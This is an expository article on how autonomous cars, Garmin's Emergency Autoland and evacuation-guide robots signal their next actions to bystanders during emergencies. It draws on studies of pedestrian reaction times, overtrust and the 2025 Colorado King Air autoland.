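# How autonomous systems tell bystanders what they are about to do when danger is developing

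## What an intention signal is, and what danger changes

Autonomous aircraft, cars, robots and software agents work among people and machines that do not control them. When something goes wrong, such a system may brake, turn, climb, land or shut something down within seconds. The people and machines nearby then need warning of its next action early enough to get out of the way, or at least to avoid making things worse. Much of the research on how to give that warning concerns driverless cars and pedestrians, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

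A driverless car on a two-lane street brakes because a cyclist has come out from behind a parked van on the far side. A woman waiting at the kerb cannot see the cyclist, so she would naturally assume the car is stopping for her. If she steps out just as the cyclist clears the lane, she and the car are about to move into the same space. Nothing has malfunctioned, but she has misunderstood why the car braked and therefore what it will do next. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *External human-machine interfaces*, writing that an automated car "can brake for whatever reason".

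The woman is a *bystander*, meaning a person or machine that the system's action may affect but that neither operates the system nor gives it orders. The cyclist and the car behind are bystanders too, whether a person or a computer drives the car. An *intention signal* is anything a system shows, says, sends or does that tells others what it will do next. It must come before the action. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement in its experiments, where a robot's intent means a message that comes before an action.

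Their results also suggest that intentions are harder to convey than conditions. On a wheeled service robot, a strip of lights pulsed red to signal a fault, and 77% of answers about its meaning were correct. When yellow lights swept along the same strip to signal a left turn, only 33% were correct. That figure rose to 77% when a small humanoid robot mounted on top turned its head, pointed and announced the turn aloud.

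### Movement, added signals, statements and instructions

The car in the street signalled only by moving. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications, finds that pedestrians still rely mainly on seeing a vehicle slow, stop or edge forward. Other signals supplement these movements. An *external display* is a light, screen, sound or projection on a vehicle addressed to people outside it, such as a band of light that comes on when the car is giving way. Researchers call it an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. Machines can also signal to each other by radio. In *intent sharing*, a machine broadcasts its planned path so that others don't have to guess it.

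Movement has an advantage over lamps because a car that is visibly slowing really is slowing, whereas a lamp can light up whatever the wheels are doing. But the same deceleration can fit several intentions, as in the street scene. Researchers disagree about whether displays are worth adding. Some whose work Tran and colleagues review argue that pedestrians already judge mainly by vehicle motion, which leaves no gap for a display to fill. Others respond that a display can replace the eye contact and gestures lost with the driver.

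An added signal is either a *statement* about the machine itself, such as "braking", or an *instruction* to the bystander, such as "walk". Researchers call statements allocentric and instructions egocentric. Some words could be either. "Stop" on the front of a car could mean that the car is stopping or that the pedestrian should stop, so Eisma and colleagues recommend keeping it off vehicles.

A statement tells bystanders what the car is doing and leaves them to work out how to respond. An instruction tells them what to do, which probably helps explain why the 103 students in one picture test found instructions clearer. The reviews that Tran and colleagues compare nonetheless mostly favour statements. A car that displays "walk" has no control over who reads it, and the advice may be right for one pedestrian but wrong for another.

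*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) introduced a distinction between legible and predictable robot motion. *Legible motion* lets an observer who does not know the machine's aim infer it quickly and with confidence. *Predictable motion* is what an observer who already knows the aim would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) explains the difference with handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for other readers, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which a friend who opened the diary would expect.

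In ambiguous situations, the movement people expect differs from the movement that shows a robot's aim soonest. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side. People would expect a straight reach, but for most of its length it could end at either object. If the arm swings wide of the wrong object from the start, its aim is clear early, but the path is longer and odder, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. Dragan and Srinivasa found that beyond a certain point, exaggerated movement confuses people and lowers their confidence in what the robot is doing.

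### The time budget

A signal is only as good as the time it leaves. The *time budget* is the time left before the danger arrives, set against the time a bystander needs to notice, understand, decide and move. For a vehicle at steady speed, a bystander can get clear only if

distance ÷ speed > noticing + understanding + deciding + moving

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. From 40 metres away, it arrives in 2.9 seconds.

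Figures for pedestrians come from a virtual-reality experiment at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2021) told 22 young men that the study was about crossing streets. Once the men were on the zebra crossing, a virtual car ran the red light and came at them, starting at 80 km/h and braking hard. It reached the point of collision about 2.2 seconds after it appeared.

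The men who saw the car took on average a little over half a second to notice it. After noticing it, those who escaped by stepping back took 0.17 seconds to start moving, those who escaped by running forward took 0.24 seconds, and those who were still hit took 0.41 seconds. The body then has to change direction. A companion study from the same laboratory, *Kinetic and Kinematic Features of Pedestrian Avoidance Behavior in Motor Vehicle Conflicts* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2021), found that going from walking forward to stepping backwards at the same pace took about 1.0 second.

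| Part of the budget | Time |
|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, 40 m away | 2.9 s |
| Noticing | about 0.5 s |
| Deciding, among those who escaped | about 0.2 s |
| Turning a forward walk into a backward step | about 1.0 s |
| Left over | about 1.2 s |

The table does not include time to understand a message, because the men had none to understand. A car was coming and they jumped. A bystander who is given a signal has to work out what it means and step far enough back, all within the remaining 1.2 seconds.

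Working out what a car is about to do can take much longer than a jump. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 32 people crossed a virtual road in front of a car that was not going to give way. Without a display, they took an average of 3.0 seconds from first looking at the car to starting to stop. With one, the average was between 2.2 and 3.0 seconds, depending on how the display was timed. The car started 35 metres away and was doing only 7 metres a second, so people had five seconds to watch it and could have responded faster than they did. But someone who took 3.0 seconds to respond to the car at 50 km/h would start to stop just as it arrived.

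Both times in this comparison could be longer. A car that brakes arrives later than dividing distance by speed suggests. The Tsinghua volunteers were healthy men aged 18 to 30, and the team excluded children and old people, who may well need longer.

When a signal starts matters as much as its wording. If it starts at a fixed distance, pedestrians get less warning from a faster car. One display that Sun and colleagues tested came on when the car was 25 metres from the pedestrian, which gives 3.6 seconds of warning at 7 metres a second. At 50 km/h it would give 1.8 seconds, barely enough for the jump alone.

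### Why danger makes signalling harder

A machine's plan may change while its signal is still showing. A car that shows "braking" may find half a second later that it cannot stop in time and should swerve. It can then keep braking, although swerving would be better, or swerve and endanger anyone who relied on the signal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) observes that a robot may make its goal perfectly clear and still violate expectations by replanning abruptly. The paper proposes that a robot's movements and fallback behaviour should become more predictable as its uncertainty grows, with added cues to clarify its next action. This is a design recommendation that the paper does not test, but it fits the arithmetic above, because a bystander with one second to spare has no time to revise a guess.

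The bystander's attention also narrows. In the control condition of an experiment in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, 18 of 20 people responded to every alarm tone, and the group missed 2% of the tones overall. Under heavy mental load they missed significantly more, although the tones were clearly audible. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes a significant number of air accidents in which pilots misheard an alarm or failed to react to it. It also reports that many pilots' first response to a blaring alarm is to find a way to silence it.

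This evidence is about workload, and fear may have different effects. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* notes that people can overlook obvious things that endanger them, but that researchers had not yet studied how acute stress affects such lapses. Workload also doesn't always slow people down. In a study by Eisma and colleagues, students who were holding digits in memory answered the car's messages faster than those with nothing to remember, possibly to be rid of the digits sooner. However, the students already knew where to look, while a bystander in the street has to notice the message first.

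Finally, a bystander in danger has no time to ask what the system means. A pedestrian who is unsure about a human driver can normally hesitate, look up and wait for a nod. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot yield or ask for clarification when it cannot make itself clear through movement. That advice is sensible in a corridor but useless with only two seconds to act. The signal therefore has to work on its own, often for someone who has never encountered it before. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) sets that standard for driverless cars, yet its scoring counts how many pedestrians understand a display after nine encounters, when an emergency may allow only one.

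### How a signal can do harm

A signal can do harm in three ways: it is false, somebody forges it, or people obey it too readily.

A false signal comes from the machine but does not match what it then does, perhaps because of a fault, a bad prediction or a change of plan after the light came on. A forged signal comes from someone else imitating the machine, for instance by sending a radio message about a car that is not there. The bystander sees or receives the same thing in both cases. Better engineering makes false signals rarer, but protecting against forgery requires a way to check who sent the signal, which a pedestrian looking at a lamp does not have.

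The third harm, *overtrust*, can occur even when the signal is correct. It means relying on a machine or its signal more than its reliability justifies. A pedestrian may walk because a car displays "walk", although the message was meant for someone else or a second vehicle is coming the other way. Researchers can test for overtrust with a *failure trial*, in which they deliberately make the signal wrong to see whether people follow it. Such work is scarce. Tran and colleagues count 14 studies of malfunctions, misleading signals and overtrust, compared with 89 of what a vehicle's message should contain.

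Even a truthful signal can weaken people's own judgement. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the display that came on at 25 metres correctly read "don't walk". People felt safer with it, but they reported paying less attention to the rest of the traffic (6.0 on a ten-point scale, against 7.1 without a display) and left a smaller time margin to a second, human-driven car. A version that lit up only when the intentions of the car and the pedestrian seemed to conflict restored the attention and part of the margin. This is a modest finding from 32 people in virtual reality, but it shows that a true message is not necessarily safe.

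It also bears on the difference between informing and manipulating. A signal informs bystanders if it gives them a fact and lets them decide what to do. Even a true signal manipulates them if it gets them to act by bypassing their judgement. For example, a driverless car that has stopped might flash "walk" faster and faster, with a rising tone, to get the crossing clear. The message is true because the car will wait, but the pressure is meant to make the pedestrian go before looking at the other lane.

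Techniques for making a machine's intentions clear can also be used to mislead. Dragan and Srinivasa describe their advance as a step from modelling what an observer believes to "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this". In their work the belief is true and helps the observer, but *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same method to deception.

Pressure is sometimes justified. With two seconds left, a shouted "get back" may be the only message there is time for, because the listener can act on it without first understanding the situation and deciding what to do. But someone who skips those steps may not notice that the instruction is mistaken, forged or meant for somebody else. As the available time shrinks, the case for giving an instruction gets stronger, but people also become less likely to catch a bad one.

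The cases below are ordered roughly from the most time available to the least. The first, an aircraft that announces its own emergency landing, has minutes. The next are a robot guiding people out of a smoke-filled building, aircraft that coordinate which one climbs, cars that share their planned movements, robots passing people, and displays for pedestrians, ending with a car display that lights up about a second before impact. Driverless taxis come next, because the law determines much of what they may signal, followed by software agents, whose bystanders may have nothing to see. The same things matter in each case: what the system signalled and to whom, how much time was left, whether the signal was true, and how people or machines responded.

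## An aircraft that announces its own emergency landing

Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, lands a small aircraft when its pilot no longer can. It chooses an airport, flies there, touches down and brakes to a stop on the runway, announcing its plans by radio. US regulators first certified it in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried it, from piston-engined models to twin-engine jets (Daleo 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). By then, it had only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

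The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, calls the crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart the direct inspiration for Garmin's Autoland. In October 1999, the Learjet carrying him flew across the United States for nearly four hours while its pilots answered no calls, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Investigators concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots. Nobody on board could tell controllers where the plane was going, and Garmin meant Autoland to provide that information as well as land the plane.

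### How the system takes over

A pilot in distress or a passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes two situations in which the system can also start by itself. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode brings the aircraft down towards air that people can breathe. In both cases, the system then checks whether the pilot responds and takes over if there is no input.

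*Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes the response to a loss of cabin pressure slightly differently. In its account, Autoland activates automatically after the descent unless someone has switched off the descent mode. Under either description, the system can hardly distinguish an unconscious pilot from an alert one who chooses not to intervene.

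The system starts to fly the aircraft within ten seconds of a button press, or two minutes after an automatic activation. Pilots can stop it during that delay, and can take back control at any time afterwards by disconnecting the autopilot.

### The radio script

Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder, which identifies it to radar, to 7700, the general emergency code. A synthetic voice then calls "Mayday" three times, gives the aircraft's registration and adds "Emergency Autoland activated, standby for more information". The call goes out on the frequency the pilot last used and on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency, which pilots call Guard.

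For the next 25 seconds the aircraft flies straight and level, unless terrain or obstacles are close. The FAA says this gives controllers time to move conflicting traffic. At 170 knots, a typical speed for one of these aircraft at low altitude, it covers a little over two kilometres in that time. The Mayday call includes no warning that the aircraft will hold its course, so only a controller who has read the guidance will expect it.

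The main message comes next, giving the registration, the words "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's distance and direction from an airport, the airport where it will land, the minutes remaining and the runway. The aircraft then begins to turn towards its destination. If the system has not found a suitable airport, it broadcasts that it is searching and repeats this every five minutes until it finds one.

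When its plan changes, Autoland usually has time to issue a correction. If it switches to another airport, because of weather for example, it immediately announces the new one on Guard. Otherwise it repeats its messages on Guard every five minutes. Once the aircraft is within 12 nautical miles (22 km) of the destination and no more than 10,000 feet above it, Autoland also broadcasts an updated time to landing to the airport's tower every 90 seconds. If there is no tower, it broadcasts on the frequency local pilots use to talk to each other.

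After landing, the voice announces a "disabled aircraft" and names the runway, repeating the message every 90 seconds on the local frequency and every five minutes on Guard. The announcement is still useful as an intention signal because the aircraft will not taxi clear, and nobody else can use the runway until someone moves it.

People on board get a different set of announcements. Garmin's engineers at first wanted to ignore passengers and concentrate on the landing, according to *Hands off*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's account of a demonstration flight. Studies and feedback from dozens of employees who were not pilots changed their minds. When Autoland starts, the screens replace the engine gauges with a simple map, the fuel left and the time to landing.

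The first spoken announcement, quoted by FLYING Magazine, says that the system is controlling the aircraft and will land at the safest airport nearby, and ends "Please remain calm". The screens tell passengers to keep their "hands and feet away from aircraft controls", as Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* shows. A later announcement, in an account by Private Air New York, says that Autoland "has already informed air traffic control of your situation". The system explains how to stow loose objects and fasten seat belts before landing, and how to undo the belts and open the door afterwards. Passengers can also talk to controllers by pressing a large on-screen microphone symbol.

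The system gives instructions to people in the cabin but only makes statements to everyone outside. This makes sense because the designers know where the passengers are sitting and what they should do, while the system has no information about where other aircraft are.

### What a one-way announcement asks of everyone else

According to the FAA's notice, Autoland does not detect or avoid other traffic, and it has no link to the collision-avoidance equipment that coordinates which of two aircraft climbs. It will not change its route on a controller's instruction. It has no information about people or vehicles on the runway, and it may land in the opposite direction to the traffic already using the airport. It also does not turn on the aircraft's lights, so they help other pilots see it only if they were already on.

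The Civil Aviation Authority adds that the aircraft will not abort its landing and try again if the runway is blocked. Older versions of the software may choose an airport with a closed runway. Newer versions can read digital closure notices, but not every equipped aircraft has the newer software.

If a controller reports a lorry on the runway, a pilot in distress can usually circle, slow down or use another runway. Autoland will carry out the landing it has announced regardless, so everyone else must work around it. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice that amended the standing orders for controllers, warned them that calls to the aircraft might go unanswered and that the system would not consider equipment or construction on the runway.

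Announcing the landing and relying on others to keep clear is reasonable at an airport with a tower, because the controller can order other aircraft away and have vehicles leave the runway, and usually has minutes to do so. Autoland selects such airports when it can. At an airport without a tower, pilots who have no radio won't hear the announcement, and those who do hear it must each decide where to go, so two of them may choose the same airspace.

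The arrangement also depends on people recognising a message they have probably never heard before. "Emergency Autoland in 13 minutes" tells a controller when the aircraft will land, but not that it cannot give way. People learn that only from notices and training.

### The Colorado landing

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks, according to a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland then engaged automatically.

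Both pilots were conscious and left the system on. Chris Townsley, the operator's chief executive, said they did so because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, nobody knew why the aircraft had lost pressure, and the system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". He said the pilots monitored the system and were ready to take back control if it malfunctioned.

AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reconstructs the timing from recordings and tracking data. At 2:05 pm the tower at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, was already keeping other aircraft out of its airspace, with the King Air still about 25 nautical miles away. Within a minute the controller described it to another pilot as "nordo", meaning it had no radio contact. About five minutes later the synthetic voice reported pilot incapacitation on the tower's frequency, gave a position two miles south of the airport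 and announced a landing on runway 30R in 19 minutes.

The tower must therefore have learned of the emergency some other way, perhaps from other controllers, who could have seen the transponder code or heard the earlier broadcasts. The first message on the tower's frequency mainly added the runway and the time.

The announced landing time seems to have been wrong. AOPA puts the landing about 36 minutes after the 1:43 departure, or roughly 2:19, which is less than ten minutes after the voice said it was 19 minutes away. These times are approximate, and AOPA does not explain the gap. The error did no harm, because the controller had already cleared the traffic and later broadcasts updated the estimate. But an estimate ten minutes later than the actual landing could do more damage than a wrong diagnosis of the pilots, since a controller who relied on it might let another aircraft land or a vehicle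 cross the runway.

The pilots did try to talk over the radio. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN he heard the automated broadcasts on Guard and then a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say they had lost cabin pressure. Niles reports in *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* that Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster flying nearby, recorded some of these calls. With Autoland engaged, the crew could transmit only on Guard. They seem not to have known this, because another pilot had to explain it to them: "It's not going to let you switch unless you cancel the Autoland."

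The recording of the tower's frequency contains no human voice from the King Air. About a minute before the landing, the controller was still calling the aircraft with "If you can hear me, any runway, cleared to land". The pilots had given the correct explanation on a different frequency from the one the person organising the response was using.

The landing went as designed. When emergency crews drove up, two people with backpacks were climbing out and the propellers were still turning. Nobody needed treatment. Controllers told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes.

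By then, news sites had reported the automated message. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* repeated the supposed cause in its headline and opening sentence, and the site later added a link to a corrected account. Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time* also needed heavy revision. In a statement, Townsley called the reports of incapacitation incorrect and blamed them "solely" on the system's automated communications.

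King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes a Garmin statement confirming that this was the first real emergency Autoland had handled from beginning to end. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company was learning from the event.

US investigators said less, and their statements cited here include no finding about why the cabin lost pressure or whether the crew should have left Autoland on. The FAA first said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that an emergency autoland system had been activated, as quoted by Sweeney and Ali (2025) in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*. It later said it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was still deciding whether the event met its criteria, according to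 AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

### Should the message give a cause?

Garmin used the words "pilot incapacitation" because the case for certifying the system assumed that nobody was able to fly, a situation Straub called "post-catastrophic". The flight manual supplement for the B200 limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation", so the message is always true if everyone follows the manual.

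Pilots were never likely to reserve Autoland for complete incapacitation. Even before it was certified, AOPA's account of a demonstration suggested that a pilot with bad weather and little fuel might reasonably use it. The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot can activate it. The system detects a button press, erratic flying or low cabin pressure, and whether the pilot gives any input, but it does not measure anyone's health. In Colorado, the pilots deliberately gave no input to cancel Autoland.

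There is still a decent argument for the current wording. From two words, controllers learn not to expect a reply and the airport learns to have an ambulance ready. Someone could die if an ambulance is needed and none is waiting, whereas sending one unnecessarily does little harm. A pilot who speaks on the radio may also still be impaired. Readers commenting on Niles's article pointed out that people short of oxygen can feel confident and believe they are making sense when they are not. A system that withdrew its warning as soon as somebody spoke might therefore withdraw it while the pilot was still unfit to fly.

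But most of that benefit does not depend on stating the cause as a fact. The Civil Aviation Authority already tells airport staff to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland activates. *Chapter 10. Emergencies*, in the FAA's standing orders for controllers, lists five things the aircraft may transmit: its call sign, the activation, its position, the intended airport and runway, and the time to landing. The list omits the cause, although the example in the 2020 notice included it. Three of the five programmed messages in the British notice also give no cause.

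Announcing the wrong cause can also lead responders to prepare for the wrong emergency. If a crew leaves Autoland on because smoke has filled the cockpit, firefighters who have heard "pilot incapacitation" may prepare for a heart attack. The consequences were smaller in Colorado. In Casey and Casey's *He Says, She Says*, the flight instructor Deanna Casey defends the crew's decision but notes that communication from the pilots could have spared some of the resources on the ground.

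Several other wordings are possible. The table compares them with the present one.

| Wording | True in Colorado? | Effect on listeners |
|---|---|---|
| "Pilot incapacitation" | No | They expect no reply and prepare for a medical emergency |
| "Possible pilot incapacitation" | Yes | They make the same preparations but have a reason to keep calling |
| "No pilot response" | Misleading, since the pilots chose not to intervene | They probably assume the pilots are unconscious |
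| "Cabin pressure lost" | Yes | They learn what set the system off, but not whether anyone can fly |
| No cause | Yes | They have to remember to assume the worst |
| "Automatic activation, pilot condition unknown" | Yes | They prepare for a medical emergency without treating it as established |

"Possible pilot incapacitation" is the smallest change, since it adds only one word and would still bring an ambulance. AOPA's account of a demonstration described the message as reporting a "possibly incapacitated pilot", which is more careful than the script regulators later published. The last wording is better still for automatic activation, because it distinguishes what the system has detected from what it has not. It would need a different version for activation by button, since either a healthy passenger or a sick pilot might have pressed it.

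Any of these could add "unable to follow instructions". That would be true at every activation, and other pilots need it more than they need a diagnosis. But each extra phrase, repeated every 90 seconds, takes up time on the frequency controllers use to direct traffic. Trials with working controllers could show which words are worth keeping.

Even with better wording, the Colorado pilots would not have been in touch with the tower. The system already detects when someone on board presses the talk button, and it holds its own messages until at least 30 seconds after the button is released. It cannot tell whether that person is a pilot or a passenger, but it could let them speak on the tower's frequency as well as on Guard. The controller could then have asked the crew what was wrong and judged the answer. Garmin has told The Air Current that it will learn from people involved in activations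 to find where it can improve the system.

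## A robot that directs people out of a smoke-filled building

Somebody who opens a door onto a smoke-filled corridor may have no way to check whether a signal is right. In 2016, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) reported on experiments in which a robot in such a corridor pointed people to a way out. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although it had just guided half of them badly.

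Paul Robinette ran the experiment for his doctorate and published the results with four colleagues in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The experiment was probably the first study of trust between people and robots in an emergency, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

People tend to leave a building by the door they came in through, and crowds can jam there. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* gives the example of the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. A robot could save lives by steering part of a crowd to another exit, but only if people followed it, and the engineers had expected them to be unwilling.

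### The experiment

The volunteers, mostly students, received $10 each and were not told about an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the cover story was that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and take a comprehension test. The team also said it was testing how well the robot guided people to a room.

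The robot had four wheels, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms for pointing. The team chose the arms after testing several designs and finding that people could not understand directions from a robot's movement alone. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so the experiment tested people's reactions, not the robot's ability to navigate.

The robot went straight to the conference room for 13 participants, but for the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Each participant then completed a survey and read the article behind a closed door while researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

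When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing towards the back of the building. Robinette explained in an interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), that the exit there was new to them and had no exit sign. There was an exit sign at the doorway they had come in through.

Everyone followed the robot, whether it had guided them well or badly before. Because the groups were so small, the earlier mistakes could still have had a modest effect, but not a large one. If only four in five people would follow a robot after seeing it fail, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in 18.

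The team then tested 16 more volunteers with a robot that made more obvious mistakes. For several of them, it stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Five people met an immobilised robot. For six, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room that had no visible exit and was blocked by furniture.

Robinette told WUSF that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door. Since all 26 in the main experiment followed it, 11 of the 16 in these smaller tests must have done so. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then most of those it directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in.

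The dark-room trial is the clearest case of failure because the robot's signal was wrong, but this evidence that people will follow a plainly wrong direction comes from six volunteers. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway people had entered by, so trying another way out was not obviously foolish. Worryingly, the robot's bad record made no visible difference to whether people in that experiment followed it.

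### Why did they follow it?

Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. It had its job written on its side and lit up when the alarm went off. Authority does affect which exit people choose when the guide is human. Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) put 131 people through a fire in a virtual metro station and found that fire wardens' instructions significantly affected their choices. The size of the effect could depend on whether the warden was a firefighter or metro staff. This finding doesn't establish that a sign and lights give a robot the same authority.

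Stress could have made people follow the robot even if they had no respect for it. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, cite research showing that people become passive in emergencies and accept most instructions. Stress may also narrow their attention to the most obvious route. Few participants noticed the exit sign, and many concentrated almost entirely on the robot. People who never noticed an alternative could not have weighed it against the robot's record, so it is doubtful that they trusted the robot at all. When the researchers asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred that trust from what they had just done.

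Participants may also have believed they were safe. They rated the emergency low for realism. Several attributed the danger to the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke without feeling at immediate risk. The 2016 paper also raises the possibility that they were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. This is hard to dismiss because the researchers had recruited them to follow a robot. Wagner and colleagues report that people followed whether or not they found the emergency realistic. But almost everyone followed, so there was little variation in behavior that realism, or anything else, could explain.

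The experiment can show whether earlier good or bad guidance changed people's behaviour, but it cannot separate the effects of authority, stress and a feeling of safety, because all three could affect both groups equally. Separating them would require more groups, such as one that met the robot without smoke or an alarm and another whose robot had no sign or lights. A group with no robot would show how many people find the back exit by themselves.

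Wagner and colleagues describe a study outside the laboratory in which a robot waited at the locked entrance of a student dormitory and asked people to let it in. There was no alarm, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot posed as a food delivery, about 80% of people who were alone admitted it. Fifteen participants thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. People can evidently defer to a robot without being in an emergency or trying to please a researcher, although opening a door is a smaller step than walking through smoke.

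### Later evacuation studies

Experiments on computer screens have produced very different results. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) gave 129 people 60 seconds to escape from each of two virtual buildings. Before each attempt, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. Among those who used it the first time, half chose not to use it again if it had failed, compared with 3% if it had guided them well.

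In another version of the task, people stood to lose a cash bonus instead of their simulated lives. Reported trust fell by the same 53% after a failure, but only 30% stopped using the robot. Some kept using it out of curiosity, and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

The question itself may explain part of the difference from the smoke experiment. The software asked people whether they wanted the robot, which reminded them that they could refuse, and it asked before the clock started. People in the corridor got no such reminder. A robot in the same room may also be harder to refuse. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot beside them told them to, but not when the robot appeared by video.

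The largest of these simulations tested whether people follow a robot when others are running the opposite way. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner gave 480 online participants 40 seconds to leave a virtual office. For half of them, a robot led the way to an exit. The others met a robot that stood still and pointed to another robot further along the route. The table gives the share who followed.

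| Situation | Robot led the way | Robots stood and pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier mistake | 75% | 27% |
| No crowd, earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd going the other way, no earlier mistake | 45% | 2% |
| Crowd going the other way, earlier mistake | 12% | 3% |

The Georgia Tech robot also pointed, with no crowd present, and everyone in the main experiment followed it. The closest figures in the on-screen study are 27% and 19%. Either people are much more sceptical of a robot on a screen than in a corridor, or the corridor experiment made them unusually compliant. The crowd's effect matters in practice because few burning buildings contain only one person.

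Physical tests of robot-guided evacuation have been inconclusive. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes another laboratory's trial in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a real robot. His own group got "mixed results" when it tried to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. Convincing emergencies are hard to stage safely, and on a university campus word spreads that the fire is fake.

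The group has therefore turned to virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and the robot's humanlike appearance as still speculative. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) outlines tests of what people do if the robot changes its directions halfway or others ignore it. Both are likely in a real fire, but the 2016 experiment included neither.

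In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still concluded from simulations, virtual reality and physical experiments that people tend to overtrust robots. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence above. A person alone with a physical robot may well follow it after seeing it fail, but many people who see the robot on a screen do not, and a crowd can lead people to ignore the robot altogether.

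### An instruction that people may not check

Unlike Autoland's broadcasts to controllers, the guide robot's pointing is an instruction. It is quick and needs no shared language, but it gives no reason. People must decide whether to follow it without a message such as "the front exit is blocked," which would tell them what to look for.

Wagner nevertheless recommends that evacuation robots "be authoritative", with beacon lights, forceful gestures and commands. People can also die because they ignore directions to leave. Many assume that an alarm is false and stay put, and after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center some were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. Wagner considers it acceptable for a robot to demand that people leave, assuming that it is trying to save them. He also argues that having no robot is better than having one that might add to the danger.

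The case for a commanding manner is stronger when the robot tells people to leave than when it tells them which way to go. Leaving is usually right in a fire, but the right route depends on where the fire is and which doors will open. A commanding manner makes an instruction more persuasive even when it is wrong. A robot at a junction can also misdirect everyone who passes, so its mistake can harm more people than one individual's would. People made this kind of error without robots during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, when public announcements told evacuees to go back to their desks.

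If the lights and arms work by keeping people from noticing another exit, they are manipulative even when the robot is right. Whether saving lives justifies that depends on how reliable the robot is, which people in the corridor cannot check.

Wagner describes virtual office evacuations in which a robot that had taken a roundabout route tried to regain people's trust with an apology, a promise to do better or a remark such as "The other exit is blocked". In a chart of the results, trust is 23% when the message came early and 70% when it came close to the decision.

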